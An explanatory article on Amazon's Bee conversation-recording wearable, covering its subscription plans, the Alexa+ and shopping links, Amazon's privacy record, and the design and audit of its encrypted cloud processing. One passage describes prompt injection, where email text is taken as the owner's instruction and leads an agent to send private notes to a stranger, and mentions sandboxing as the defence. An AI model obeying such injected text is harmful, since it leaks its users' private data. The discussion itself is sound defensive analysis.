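No controlled study of Bee appears to exist, so the evidence that it helps people is anecdotal. Siegler got some support from Bee for his side of an argument about a bar bill. Song disliked much of the experience but found the summaries of work meetings convenient and thought this use appropriate. Her spouse hated the device and thought it wasn't useful enough to justify the loss of privacy. Zollo says customers ask Bee about commitments they have lost track of, which shows that some of them want this help, but not that they then keep more of those commitments.

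Bee does seem to work best in meetings, because people there mostly take turns, stay on a subject and say out loud who will do what. They often know roughly what the notes should contain, so they can spot a bad one. Conversation at home is full of jokes, half-sentences and noise from the television. Even a correct note can be unwelcome at home. Song realised that the Pioneer was still listening when she was in the bathroom with stomach trouble, and the app later suggested that she buy more Lactaid, a remedy for people who can't digest milk.

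It's reasonable to expect some benefit from Bee's reminders, since text reminders from clinics reduce missed appointments. But a clinic already knows the date of the appointment, while Bee has to work it out from overheard speech. Owners also spend time reading the notes and rejecting false ones, and they may pay less attention to a conversation when a device is taking notes. Amazon, however, argues that people can be more present when they don't have to memorise details. Both effects are plausible, and which is larger probably varies from person to person.

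A proper study wouldn't be difficult. Researchers could give a Frontier to a few hundred people and have each person use it only in randomly chosen weeks. With participants' consent, they could also record some conversations separately to get an accurate list of what everyone had promised. They could then measure how many promises people kept with and without Bee, how many to-dos were false, and how much time people spent on corrections. A group using pen and paper would be worth including, because writing a short reminder such as "ring pharmacy, Sam" takes about three seconds.

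An owner can roughly test Bee's accuracy at home by spending a week writing down the commitments from each conversation as soon as it ends, before looking at the app, and then comparing the two lists. The results won't give other people a usable error rate, but they will reveal both missing and false to-dos and show whether Bee works well around the owner's family, office and television.

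## What does Bee Pro add, and how do Alexa+ and Amazon shopping use conversations?

Without a subscription, Frontier owners get summaries of their conversations and can look back 14 days. Bee Pro, at $11.99 a month, removes that limit and adds most of the features Amazon advertised at launch, including the links to Alexa+ and Amazon.com. The shopping link has attracted the most suspicion because it gives a retailer a reason to care what people talk about.

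### The two plans, line by line

| Feature | Free plan | Bee Pro | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation summaries and recaps | Last 14 days | Unlimited | Press |
| Memories | Last 14 days | Unlimited, with daily memories | Press |
| Suggested to-dos | No, according to one report | Yes | Press |
| Chat assistant | No | Yes | Press |
| Templates for lectures, care plans and so on | No | Yes | Press |
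| Desktop app | No | Yes | Bee and press |
| Mail and calendar links | No | Yes | Bee and press |
| Photo and health links | No | Yes | Bee |
| Alexa+ link | No | Yes | Bee and press |
| Amazon.com link | No | Yes | Bee and press |

Bee confirms on its home page that all links to other services require Pro, and in a notice to earlier customers that the desktop app does too. The other rows rely on launch coverage by Rao and EconoTimes, who agree on the main points but differ on to-dos. EconoTimes lists "suggested tasks" as a Pro feature, while Rao doesn't assign them to either plan.

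If EconoTimes is right, free users have to read the summaries and pick out the tasks themselves. Someone who promises to buy dish soap would get a summary that mentions soap instead of a reminder to buy it. Anyone who wants a Frontier mainly for its to-dos should check this before buying.

The free plan's 14-day limit also rules out some obvious uses. A student can't go back to October's lectures in December unless they copied the notes somewhere else. An owner who wants to ask the chat assistant what a colleague promised about the budget a month ago needs Pro, because the conversation is too old for the free plan and that plan doesn't include the assistant.

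Neither Rao nor EconoTimes makes clear whether Bee deletes a free user's older notes or only hides them. Deleting them would arguably make the free plan more private than Bee Pro. If Bee only hides them, subscribing later might bring them back, but until then notes about other people would stay on a server where even the user couldn't read them.

Low (2026), in *Bee unveils two AI note-taking devices*, called the devices cheap and colourful but warned that buyers would need Pro to make the most of them. That seems right, because the free plan leaves out most of the features that set Bee apart from a simple transcription app. It is still a reasonable way to find out whether the summaries are any good.

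### What the first year costs

New customers get a month of Pro free. Someone who buys a Frontier and then keeps the monthly plan pays for eleven months in the first year:

$74.99 + 11 × $11.99 = $206.88

The total for the Eclipse is $231.88. Both figures exclude sales tax. By the seventh monthly payment, a Frontier owner has spent more on the subscription than on the device.

EconoTimes also reports a yearly plan at $99.99, which the other launch coverage doesn't mention. If Amazon does offer it, the costs look like this:

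| | Bee Frontier | Bee Eclipse |
|---|---|---|
| Device alone | $74.99 | $99.99 |
| First year, monthly plan after the free month | $206.88 | $231.88 |
| First year, yearly plan | $174.98 | $199.98 |
| Two years, monthly plan | $350.76 | $375.76 |
| Two years, yearly plan | $274.97 | $299.97 |

The yearly plan is cheaper than paying monthly if an owner stays for at least nine paid months. It costs more if they lose interest sooner, which may well happen with this kind of gadget. The free month is long enough to test the to-dos for a week and cancel before paying.

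According to EconoTimes, Bee says subscriptions help pay for the AI services behind the Pro features. This is plausible, since processing hours of conversation on remote servers costs money. It also bears on the argument about shopping, because Amazon has less need to make money from subscribers' conversations if each subscriber pays $144 a year.

### Pioneer owners and the $19 fee

People who bought a Pioneer before 15 October 2026 keep their existing features for free. New features, such as the desktop app, go into Pro, and those owners can choose whether to upgrade.

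This leaves the earliest customers better off than new ones. Bee says even the unfinished Android version of the Pioneer's app included suggested to-dos and the chat assistant. Someone who bought a wristband for $49.99 in 2025 can therefore ask the assistant questions for free, but a customer who paid $74.99 in November 2026 has to subscribe. Bee's notice covers only the Pioneer, so the free features may not carry over if an owner switches to a Frontier.

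The new plan also costs less than the $19 a month that TechRadar reported in July 2025. Notebookcheck, a gadget review site, reported at about the same time that the wristband needed no paid subscription. Bee was then planning a paid tier that would add advanced search, specialised agents and deeper personalisation.

Most likely, $19 was an early price for an optional tier that Bee had planned. Bee's assurance that Pioneer owners keep what they have "always had, for free" supports this. The eventual paid plan costs 37% less than $19, although it also covers some features that Pioneer owners get for free.

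### Asking Alexa about a conversation

Once an owner connects the two accounts, Alexa+ can use Bee's notes to answer questions. Bee's examples are "What are my Bee insights from yesterday?" and "What are my Bee to-dos?" Amazon also suggests asking for a meeting summary or the name of a book that a friend suggested.

Finding the book a friend recommended is harder than the other three requests. The software has to search the notes for a recommendation, work out which friend the owner means and return a title that the speech recogniser may have transcribed badly from across a table, whereas Alexa only has to fetch a to-do list to read it out. If it works, the book request is also the most useful of the four, because few people would scroll through two weeks of summaries to find a title.

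Amazon's Prime membership includes Alexa+ for everyone in a member's household. Alexa+ works on Alexa-enabled devices, on a website and in a phone app. *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about* (Hively, 2026) lists Echo Show and Echo Dot speakers and tablets among the ways to use it. Rao says Bee connects to "compatible Echo devices", so some older speakers may not support the connection.

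People without Prime can chat with Alexa+ by text for free, but the full version costs them $19.99 a month. That is $239.88 a year, more than the combined price of a Frontier and eleven months of Pro. Amazon hasn't said whether the free chat can access Bee's notes. If it can't, the Alexa link makes sense only for Prime members.

An Echo speaker answers out loud, so everyone in the room can hear. If an owner who is quietly looking for a new job asks for her to-dos while her family is making dinner, Alexa might read out "call the recruiter back". The notes also contain other people's business. A colleague who talked about his divorce over lunch didn't expect the owner's children to hear a summary of it. Asking through the Alexa phone app with headphones on avoids the problem, but the owner could just as easily open the Bee app.

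It's less clear whether someone else in the house can ask Alexa for the owner's Bee notes. Alexa can learn to recognise household members' voices, but Amazon doesn't mention any voice check or PIN when it describes the link between Alexa and Bee. Owners can test this by having someone else ask Alexa for "my Bee to-dos".

Amazon has published more detail about a similar link to Oura, which makes a health-tracking ring. According to Amazon's *Manage Your Oura Experience on Alexa+*, only the primary holder of an Amazon account can link a ring, and only one ring per account. Oura then sends sleep, activity and heart-rate data to Amazon's cloud, where Amazon encrypts it, handles it under its general Privacy Notice and uses it for personalisation. Amazon may have built the Bee link differently, but if it works the same way, notes that pass to Alexa would come under Amazon's general rules as well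 as Bee's, and the limit on who can link an account wouldn't determine who can ask the speaker a question.

Either way, the link creates an exception to Bee's central privacy promise: "Not even Amazon can access your data unless you choose to share it." Owners who connect Alexa are choosing to share. Alexa needs the words of a summary to read it aloud, so at least the part of the notes that answers the question has to leave the encrypted system where Bee keeps them.

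Alexa also keeps a record of the question. Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs* says users can review and delete their voice recordings, the transcripts and their typed requests. These contain what the owner said or typed to Alexa. Bee's information would be in Alexa's reply, and the passage on deletion doesn't mention replies. An owner who deletes a sensitive conversation in Bee may want to check the Alexa history as well.

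### From a remark to a product suggestion

An owner has to pay for Pro and then connect Bee to Amazon.com to use the shopping link, which Bishop describes as opt-in. An owner who does neither shouldn't see any suggestions based on conversations.

Omar, for example, has done both. He wears his Frontier to coffee with his friend Ruth and presses the button with her permission. Ruth says her doctor wants her to check her blood pressure at home, but she has no idea which monitor to get. Omar says he'll ask his sister, who is a nurse.

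At some point after the conversation, Bee's software searches it for things to buy. Amazon hasn't described this step, but a language model could do it easily enough by listing every product in the transcript that somebody wanted, needed or had run out of. Amazon's shop then finds matching products. The next time Omar opens the Amazon homepage, or the Bee app on his phone or computer, he may see a row of blood-pressure monitors. Amazon calls these recommendations and doesn't suggest that Bee places orders, so Omar would still have to choose a monitor and pay.

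Whether Ruth's remark would trigger this depends on whose wording is accurate. Amazon writes that Bee surfaces "items you mention", which taken literally covers only Omar. Bishop writes of products that "people mention", which would include Ruth. Bee more broadly promises suggestions based on "insights from your life". By that description, an owner who complained about sleeping badly three mornings in a row might see suggestions for pillows, even if nobody had named a product.

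Even if Amazon confirmed that the software ignores everyone but the owner, some of what other people say could still influence the suggestions. Speaker separation makes mistakes, so some of Ruth's sentences would be attributed to Omar. People also repeat each other. If Omar asks "A blood-pressure monitor, like the one my dad has?", he has mentioned the item himself, and the suggestion reflects Ruth's health just as much.

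The errors that spoil to-dos can also lead to bad shopping recommendations. If the new devices still mistake television for real conversation, as Victoria Song's Pioneer did, an advert playing in the background could lead to a personalised recommendation. Software that only looks for product names could also mistake "don't buy that blender" for interest in buying it.

These mistakes matter more when the homepage reveals something private than when it just shows an unwanted blender. Many couples and families share an Amazon account. If Omar's wife opens it on the kitchen tablet and sees blood-pressure monitors at the top, she may conclude that her husband is ill, or guess correctly that Ruth is. Less seriously, the homepage could also spoil a surprise present.

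### What passes to Amazon.com?

In its description of the shopping link, Amazon doesn't say what information the shop receives, how long the shop keeps it or whether it is used for advertising. Some of this can be inferred from how the feature has to work.

Bee could in principle suggest products inside its app without sending any data to Amazon's shop. Its software could hold a copy of the catalogue, do the matching within Bee's encrypted system and show the result only to Omar. But Amazon's ordinary servers put together the Amazon homepage, so suggestions there would require sending those servers at least the list of products to show him.

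How much more they learn depends on the design. Bee might pass on only the words "blood-pressure monitor". It might add that the monitor is for a friend and that she is new to this, which would improve the suggestion but reveal far more about Ruth. Or it might send the passage from the transcript and let the shop's software interpret it. Each design would fit Bee's privacy promises less well than the one before, and an owner can't tell from the launch announcement alone which one Amazon chose.

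An owner can disconnect Amazon.com, but Amazon hasn't explained whether this also deletes the information the shop has already received. Deleting the conversation in Bee may not delete it. A sensible rule would be to discard suggestions the owner has ignored for a few weeks, since the need for a product like dish soap doesn't last long.

Amazon could show Omar adverts for health products elsewhere without passing Bee's notes to its advertising business. If he clicks on one of the monitors, the click goes into his browsing history, and Amazon uses that kind of shopping activity to choose adverts. Customers can delete items from their browsing history and turn off interest-based adverts in their account settings, though most people probably never open either page.

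Amazon has already connected speech to advertising in roughly this way with Alexa. In *Your Echos are Heard* (2022), Iqbal and colleagues set up Echo speakers for invented users, had each one talk to Alexa about different interests, and recorded the adverts and advertisers' bids that followed. Advertisers bid up to 30 times as much for some of these users as for a comparison user with no such history. Amazon responded that it doesn't sell customers' personal information, but confirmed that a purchase or song request made through Alexa may affect which adverts a customer sees.

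Amazon gave a similar assurance when it bought Bee, and it may well be true. But most people are asking a broader question, since a company can keep every word to itself and still earn money by using those words to choose which products to show someone.

### Why a retailer would want this

A shop normally finds out that someone wants a product when they search for it. By then they may have compared prices, asked friends or gone to a competitor. Bee could give Amazon this information days earlier, when Ruth has only just heard from her doctor. Amazon can earn from the sale, from the fees that other sellers pay it, and from brands that pay for a prominent place in its listings. Advertising brought it about $56 billion in 2024. In July 2025, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors he expected advertising to play a role in longer conversations with Alexa+ over time.

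Amazon's defence is that the customer decides. The shopping link stays off until the owner connects it, the owner chooses when Bee listens, and Amazon has no access to Bee's data unless the owner shares it. In January 2026 Amazon described Bee as learning from information that customers "choose to share". The feature would also save some people a little effort. Someone who has promised to buy dish soap, as in the announcement's example, and who buys it from Amazon anyway would find it already on the screen.

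In *Amazon's new Bee AI device can turn every conversation into a shopping opportunity*, a TechRadar opinion piece published five days after the launch, Eric Hal Schwartz grants that a device that remembers appointments and promises could save a lot of time. But he objects to turning every casual conversation into "a potential shopping cart". Security Boulevard's *Amazon AI Privacy Panic* (2025) raised a similar worry when Amazon announced that it was buying Bee, comparing the wristband to a panopticon, a prison designed so that a guard can watch any inmate at any time.

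Two of the critics' arguments seem strong. The first is that the owner's consent doesn't cover Ruth, a point that Dotson (2026), in *Amazon debuts two new AI wearable devices*, attributes to privacy advocates. The second is that an assistant owned by a shop may give different help from one that isn't. If Omar's father mentioned last week that he has a spare monitor, the most helpful reminder would be that Ruth could borrow it, but Amazon earns nothing from a loan. There's no evidence that Bee holds back such reminders, but Amazon has a commercial incentive to hold them back, and owners would find it hard to notice a suggestion they never got.

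The panopticon comparison is weaker because inmates can't opt out of being watched, whereas owners can use Bee without connecting it to Amazon shopping. The subscription also gives Amazon a reason to be careful, since customers who feel spied on may cancel. Still, only subscribers can turn on the shopping link, so people have to pay to get its recommendations.

Bee may also become less independent from the rest of Amazon. In January, The Star's *Amazon has big hopes for wearable AI* (2026) suggested that Bee might not remain a separate brand for much longer. Amazon's Daniel Rausch called it "certainly an Amazon device and service at this point". Amazon kept the Bee name for the October launch, but the two new links tie Bee more closely to the parts of Amazon that sell things.

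### Amazon's record with Alexa and Ring

Amazon has held recordings from people's homes for more than a decade, so its promises can be compared with its record. In May 2023 it agreed to settle two complaints from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. It would pay $25 million over Alexa and $5.8 million over Ring, the doorbell and home camera maker it bought in 2018. Amazon denied breaking the law in either case.

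The Alexa case is the closer parallel to Bee. The FTC alleged that Amazon kept children's voice recordings indefinitely by default and that, when parents asked it to delete them, it kept the written transcripts for a significant period without telling the parents. Bee's transcripts also outlive the audio, but Amazon states this openly, and owners can delete them. The case still shows why a promise to delete recordings doesn't by itself protect what people said, since the transcripts can remain.

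The worst conduct in the Ring case happened before Amazon owned the company. According to the FTC, Ring once let every employee and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine watch any customer's videos. In 2017 one employee viewed thousands of recordings from at least 81 women, some from cameras in bedrooms and bathrooms. But the complaint also alleged security failures after the sale. In 2019 and early 2020, attackers got into the accounts of about 55,000 US customers, and the FTC blamed Ring for failing to take standard precautions. With Bee, Amazon has tried to use encryption to prevent employees from snooping. If it works as described, it is a stronger safeguard than a staff policy.

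In the third episode, Amazon removed a setting called "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", which let a few Echo models turn a request into text at home and send only the text to Amazon. In March 2025 Amazon emailed users that the setting would end on March 28, two weeks later, because its new generative AI features needed the processing power of its cloud. Amazon said that fewer than 0.03% of customers had used the setting, and it moved them to one under which it deletes recordings after processing them.

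Amazon broke no law by removing the setting, and it gave notice. But the people who lost the setting had cared enough to find it, and some may have bought their speaker because of it. Bee's rule against storing audio is also a company policy, so Amazon could change it with a similar email if a future feature worked better with recordings. One such feature might let owners replay a disputed sentence.

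In April 2024, the FTC sent about $5.6 million in refunds to Ring customers. In July 2025, a federal judge in Seattle allowed Alexa users across the United States to sue as a group over claims that Amazon had recorded and kept private conversations without proper disclosure. Amazon denies the claims. Two months later, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a separate FTC case, which accused it of signing up millions of people for Prime without their clear consent and making it hard to cancel. Amazon did not admit wrongdoing in the settlement.

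The Prime case is relevant to a product whose defenders rely on the words "opt in", although it did not involve microphones. An opt-in protects people more when it is presented as a plain question with two equal buttons than as a large "Continue" button during setup. Ring's Search Party feature is another reason for caution. Introduced in 2025, it uses neighbours' outdoor cameras to look for lost dogs, and Ring switched it on by default for eligible cameras.

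These cases give reason to worry that Amazon keeps more than customers expect and changes settings when its plans change. None of them involved Amazon secretly selling conversations, which many people fear. An owner who wants Pro for the longer history can subscribe and leave Amazon.com unconnected. It would be sensible to check after a major app update that it's still unconnected.

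## Who can read what Bee hears?

Amazon says only the owner can read what Bee hears. It says it encrypts the transcripts, summaries, to-dos and "memories" that remain once the audio is gone. The encryption system, Bee Private Compute, offers more protection than a promise that employees won't look. But an audit published in September 2026 reportedly found seven high-severity flaws in it. Even without flaws, the system would leave the notes readable on the owner's phone and in some of the services the owner connects.

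### What Amazon promises

In the launch announcement, Amazon wrote that "audio is processed in real time then deleted". On its news site, Amazon adds that Bee encrypts transcripts, summaries and to-dos "with keys only you control". A key is a long random number that software uses to scramble the text, and nobody can unscramble the text without it.

The audio has to exist somewhere for a short time so that software can transcribe it. Amazon claims that nothing stores it afterwards. An owner can't confirm this by using the device, because the notes would be the same if a server secretly kept a copy.

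The text lasts much longer. According to Fernandez, derived data stays in storage until it expires or the owner deletes it. On its page about the two plans, Bee describes the free plan's 14-day limit as a limit on "storage", which suggests that it deletes older notes rather than just hiding them. After five years, a Pro subscriber who never deletes anything will have five years of other people's conversations stored as text in Amazon's cloud.

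The same page lists transcripts as a Pro feature, so free users get a summary with no transcript to check it against. It's unclear whether Bee keeps the transcripts it makes these summaries from.

### Ten million tokens a year

AI Engineer's *Privacy-Preserving Intelligence for an Always-On Personal Agent* (2026), a conference talk by Bee's founding engineer Steve Korshakov, gives some idea of how much text this is. Korshakov estimated that one wearer captures about ten million tokens a year. A token is the unit of text a language model works with, and in English it averages roughly three quarters of a word. At the usual 150 words a minute, the estimate works out like this:

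10,000,000 tokens × 0.75 = 7.5 million words

7.5 million words ÷ 150 words a minute = 50,000 minutes, or about 833 hours

That is about thirteen times the length of *War and Peace*, or about two and a quarter hours of speech a day. Korshakov didn't explain how he arrived at the figure, and someone who uses Bee only for a weekly meeting will produce far less.

All those words would take up around 45 megabytes, less than many phone apps. A thief would have to transcribe 833 hours of audio before searching it, but could search the text for a name, a salary or the word "divorce" in under a second, or ask a language model what the owner fears most. Bee also links remarks made months apart, which would save the thief some work. For someone who wants to know about a person's life, the derived data may well be more useful than the recordings.

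Korshakov said that people usually tell friends and family something extremely sensitive within the first week, and that a week is enough to learn "virtually everything about the person". He called Bee one of the most sensitive capture devices on the market. These are striking claims from the seller's own engineer, though he had a reason to stress the danger because he was explaining why his security system was necessary.

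### Why ordinary encryption isn't enough

For years, companies have encrypted stored data and data sent over the internet. But a request to an AI model sits in the computer's memory as readable text while the model processes it, as Kerner (2026) explains in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*. Anyone who controls that computer can in principle read the request.

A messaging service can avoid the problem because its servers only pass on encrypted messages, without needing to decrypt them. Bee's servers have to transcribe, summarise and search conversations, so they need access to the unencrypted content.

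Confidential computing is meant to close the gap by running software on machines set up so that even their operator can't read the data being processed. Bee Private Compute uses Amazon's own version, according to Fernandez. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, rents out computers built on its Nitro System, which combines special cards, a security chip and a hypervisor, the software that divides one physical computer among several customers. AWS says its operators have no mechanism for getting into a customer's machine.

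That guarantee is useful to most customers. A hospital that rents a Nitro machine is protected from AWS staff, and its own engineers can still log in and read the records, as they may need to. With Bee, Amazon both provides the machines and uses them, so the engineers who would normally have the login work for the company that the notes are supposed to be safe from. Korshakov named this as the big change when Bee joined Amazon, because the guarantees Bee had as an AWS customer no longer covered the people it now had to guard against.

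Bee therefore needed machines its own team can't see inside, and a way for each owner's phone to confirm this before sending anything.

### How Bee Private Compute works

Fernandez summarises Amazon's September 2026 description of the system. That description is consistent with Korshakov's talk, which covers the keys in more detail.

The owner's phone generates the encryption key and holds the only permanent copy. Encryption is always on, and no setting turns it off.

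Before the phone lets a server use the key, it requests an attestation, a cryptographic proof of which software the server is running. When the server starts, the system underneath it calculates a fingerprint of the software, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. That system then signs the fingerprint in a way the software can't forge.

The phone also looks for that software in a transparency log, a public list of the versions allowed to run that can be added to but not altered. Bee uses Sigstore, a logging service popular with open-source programmers. Each new state of the log depends mathematically on all the earlier entries, so anyone who keeps a copy can tell if an old entry has changed. The phone should refuse any version that isn't listed, which makes it harder for Amazon to secretly give one customer a version that leaks her notes. The log deters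 this only if somebody reads it. Trail of Bits' *2025 Year in Review* describes the security firm's work on a monitoring tool that helps developers spot tampering in Sigstore's log.

If the checks succeed, the phone shares its key with Bee's main server, which copies it to a limited group of similar machines. They keep the key in memory for at most seven days. This lets Bee keep working while the phone is off. Korshakov considered 24 hours too short because an owner might not open the phone for a day, and Bee would then miss something.

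If the owner opens the app every morning, the phone presumably renews the servers' temporary copy of the key long before it expires, so the servers have a usable key almost all the time. Amazon's phrase "keys only you control" accurately describes where the permanent copy is, but it doesn't mean Bee has to ask the owner each time it opens the notes.

Bee runs the language models on its own machines inside the protected system, because sending notes to an outside AI company would expose them. Those machines never receive the key, only the text they have to process. Someone who broke into one should therefore be able to read only the passages it was processing at the time, while the rest of the archive stayed encrypted.

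A dishonest or careless software update could undo all this. Korshakov said the aim was that nobody at Amazon could ship a change unnoticed. A separate Amazon team controls the transparency log, and Bee's apps and servers have that team's signing keys built in, so Bee's engineers can't approve their own work. Very senior employees have to sign off, which is slow, so Bee splits each release into a base layer with the measuring tools and a manifest that lists the programs to run on top.

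Korshakov counted about 20,000 lines of custom code, most of which checks attestations. His team wrote it in a memory-safe language, which prevents some of the most common security bugs, and used established software for the rest. He and his colleagues had built their own encryption when he worked at Telegram, an approach he called questionable and didn't want to repeat.

### One sentence, from the microphone to storage

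Priya has Bee Pro and is wearing a Frontier, with her sister's agreement, when her sister Meera says, "The biopsy is on the ninth."

The Frontier's microphones pick up Meera's sentence, and the device sends the audio to Priya's phone. The phone has already checked Bee's server, so it forwards the audio over an encrypted connection. A speech-to-text model transcribes the sentence, and the software deletes the audio. The sentence is briefly readable inside the protected machine, but if the system works, no Amazon employee can see it.

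A language model then writes a summary, "Meera has a biopsy on the 9th", and perhaps a reminder to ring her that evening. The main server encrypts the transcript and the notes with Priya's key and puts them in Amazon's storage. An employee who opened the file there would see meaningless characters.

A few days later Priya asks the chat assistant when Meera's appointment is. The server still has the key in memory, so it decrypts the relevant notes and passes them to a language model. The answer goes back to Priya's phone, where anyone who can see the screen can read about the biopsy.

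After that, she goes trekking and leaves her phone off for ten days. The servers discard the key within seven days of the last loan. Her notes stay in storage, but neither Bee nor Amazon should be able to open them until the phone is back online and repeats the checks.

If Priya loses the phone, she could also lose her notes, because the phone holds the only permanent copy of the key, unless Bee has some form of backup. Korshakov's talk didn't cover lost phones or how the desktop app uses a key stored on the phone. A backup would let owners recover their notes, but it would also create a second place from which somebody could steal the key.

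### How much can outsiders check?

A fingerprint in a log identifies the software that is running but doesn't show what it does. Korshakov said that anyone can look up Bee's entries in Sigstore, and that Bee can give auditors any version it has deployed. Bee chooses the auditing firms, and the full audit material isn't public, according to AI Engineer's write-up. An owner can therefore confirm that her phone accepts only logged software, but she has to rely on Amazon and the auditors to know what that software does with her notes.

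*confidential processing* (jer and extro, 2026) describes a similar cloud service for a journaling app called solstone. jer and extro publish the recipe for their software, and outsiders can recompute many of its fingerprints. But they have no public log outside their control and no outside audit yet, whereas Bee has a public log and has worked with auditors. An owner would ideally want all of these protections.

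Jer and extro also acknowledge that attestation proves only what software a machine started with. Nothing in their design "watches what that software does afterwards". If a bug in the approved version caused it to write summaries to an unencrypted file, the attestation would still be valid.

Another weakness is that Amazon both designed the Nitro System and signs its attestations. Solstone's app instead checks signatures from the chipmakers AMD and NVIDIA, which have no obvious interest in users' data. If Bee relies on Nitro alone, as Fernandez's summary suggests, the owner is trusting Amazon's hardware to verify Amazon's software, so the proof is less independent than the word "cryptographic" suggests. Deliberate cheating seems unlikely, because it would need help from several divisions and would endanger a cloud business that banks and governments pay for.

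Honest mistakes are a more realistic worry. In *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, Miller (2026) describes two incidents that November at companies that run AI models on protected hardware. At one, the breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At the other, an attacker exploited a flaw in the software inside the protected machine. Volunteer reviewers had noticed part of that flaw in August but missed the steps the attacker later used. Neither incident involved Bee, and the hardware itself does not seem to have failed in either case.

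### What the auditors found

According to Fernandez, Trail of Bits reviewed Bee Private Compute for eight weeks and published 21 findings in September 2026, seven of them high severity. His secondhand figures are weaker evidence than the auditors' own report would be, partly because he doesn't say which flaws Amazon has fixed.

Fernandez names four of the problems, and each undercuts a different part of the design:

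- Bee kept unencrypted conversation summaries in a search index, the lookup table that lets software find notes quickly. Encrypting the originals does little good if a readable copy sits beside them.
- When an attestation failed, the failure didn't stop the release of the keys. A server could fail the test and still receive what it needed to open the notes.
- The models' caches, which hold recent work so that the software needn't repeat it, didn't separate one user from another.
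- Some interfaces for connected services received data without a check that the owner had agreed to share it.

The attestation flaw looks like the worst of these, since the rest of the system depends on that check. The search index is nearly as bad because anyone with access to it could have read the summaries without a clever attack, whatever Amazon said about keys. The cache problem seems common in this kind of system. Jer and extro list two cache weaknesses among the gaps in their own service and plan to fix them in the next version.

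If Bee's customers were already using the version that Trail of Bits examined, some Pioneer owners had readable summaries on a server. Otherwise, the audit caught the problem before it affected customers. Fernandez doesn't say which happened, only that the findings describe the system at the time of the audit and not necessarily later versions.

That was the case with WhatsApp. Its owner, Meta, built a comparable system, Private Processing, so that AI could summarise encrypted messages. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists the results of that review, which make the Bee figures easier to judge:

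| | Bee Private Compute | WhatsApp Private Processing |
|---|---|---|
| Date | September 2026 (published) | August 2025 |
| Effort | 8 weeks | 12 weeks |
| High severity | 7 | 8 |
| Medium | 7 | 4 |
| Low | 2 | 4 |
| Informational | 5 | 12 |
| Total | 21 | 28 |
| Fixes | Fernandez doesn't say | Meta patched the flaws that compromised privacy |

Bee's seven high-severity findings seem less alarming given that Meta, which has far more experience with encrypted messaging, had eight. One of Meta's also concerned attestation. The app couldn't be sure that the proof it received was fresh, so it might have accepted an old one. Two thirds of Bee's findings were of high or medium severity, compared with 43% of WhatsApp's. I wouldn't read much into that difference, because the systems and the length of the reviews differed, and the auditors' instructions may have too.

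Trail of Bits reports in *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) that it did the audit before launch and that Meta patched the vulnerabilities that compromised WhatsApp's privacy model. A TEE, or trusted execution environment, is the protected part of a computer that confidential computing relies on. The auditors conclude that TEEs aren't "a silver bullet", since a single missing check can create a vulnerability.

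An audit can identify flaws in a particular version and, if the auditors go back, confirm that the repairs work, but it can't show that no other flaws remain. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), a review of Google's comparable system for the security firm NCC Group, has a notice at the front saying that the firm's work "does not guarantee the security of a system". For Bee, the most valuable document would be a list of the 21 findings with the date Amazon fixed each one.

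Amazon deserves some credit for allowing publication of the September review, because Trail of Bits releases only the reports its clients approve. Korshakov had described Bee's audits as private in his talk, before the review came out.

### Ways around the encryption

Anyone who picks up the owner's unlocked phone can read the notes without breaking the encryption, because the app decrypts them for whoever is holding the phone. That could be a thief or a jealous partner who knows the passcode, and the partner is probably more likely to care what the notes say. On an iPhone with iOS 18 or later, the owner can require Face ID to open an individual app, which helps against somebody who borrows the phone for a minute, but deleting old conversations helps more.

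Connected apps create copies outside Bee's system. If Bee puts Meera's appointment into Google Calendar, Google also has a copy and handles it under its own rules. Similarly, an email draft about the biopsy goes to Gmail or Outlook. Korshakov said owners can also extract all their Bee data and connect it to other systems or AI agents. The security of that data then depends on where the owner puts it. Notes sent to Alexa+ and details sent to Amazon.com also leave Bee's protection, though they stay within Amazon.

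Software can also misuse access that it legitimately has. Somebody in Korshakov's audience asked what would stop an AI agent from wiping a disk or helping with a ransomware attack, which encryption doesn't prevent. A related risk for Bee is that a language model treats text in an email as an instruction from the owner. If the model can read private notes and also write emails, it could then send the notes to a stranger. Korshakov said that after several experiments he thought nothing worked except sandboxing, which means confining the agent to an area where it can't do much harm, and putting something between the agent and whatever it tries to change. One way to do the latter would be to show the owner every email before it goes out.

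Encryption also doesn't hide everything about how people use Bee. Amazon's *Privacy Notice*, which appears on Bee's website, says the company automatically collects information about customers' use of its services. Amazon also has to know who pays for Bee Pro, and its servers normally receive the network address of any phone that connects. These records might show that Priya's phone was exchanging data with Bee between nine and eleven one evening, but not what she and Meera talked about.

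And all of this protects the conversation after Bee has captured it. It doesn't supply Meera's consent to the capture.

### What a court could get from Amazon

A company can be forced to hand over only what it has. What Amazon has depends on which part of the system the demand reaches and whether that part works as described:

| Situation | What Amazon could hand over |
|---|---|
| The police have the owner's unlocked phone | Nothing they need, since they can read the notes in the app |
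| Bee has written to Gmail, Google Calendar or Outlook | Its own encrypted copy; Google or Microsoft could supply a readable one |
| The owner has shared data with Alexa+ or Amazon.com | Whatever those services received and kept, probably in readable form |
| A software flaw has left notes unencrypted | The exposed notes, such as summaries in a search index |
| The police have only a warrant for Bee data, and the encryption works | Scrambled notes, account and payment details, and records of use |

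Deleting the audio should spare Amazon the kind of demand it faced over its Echo speaker. Police in Bentonville, Arkansas, investigating a man's death in 2015, wanted recordings from a suspect's Echo. Amazon fought the warrant, then handed over the data in 2017 after the suspect agreed. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

Encryption also limits what Amazon can voluntarily give the police. US law lets companies share data with the police without a warrant when they believe somebody is in serious danger. In 2022, Amazon told Senator Ed Markey that Ring had shared customers' videos this way 11 times that year. If Bee's encryption works, Amazon couldn't hand over Bee's notes, even if the owner were missing and the notes included where she had planned to go. Most owners would probably accept this drawback, though it is a real one.

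Investigators may still be able to read scrambled notes. With a court order, they could have Amazon preserve a copy, and they could look for the key later on the owner's phone. Deleting the notes in the app might not help by then, because the old key would still open the preserved copy. In the United States, police generally need a warrant to search a phone, and courts disagree about when they can force a suspect to unlock it.

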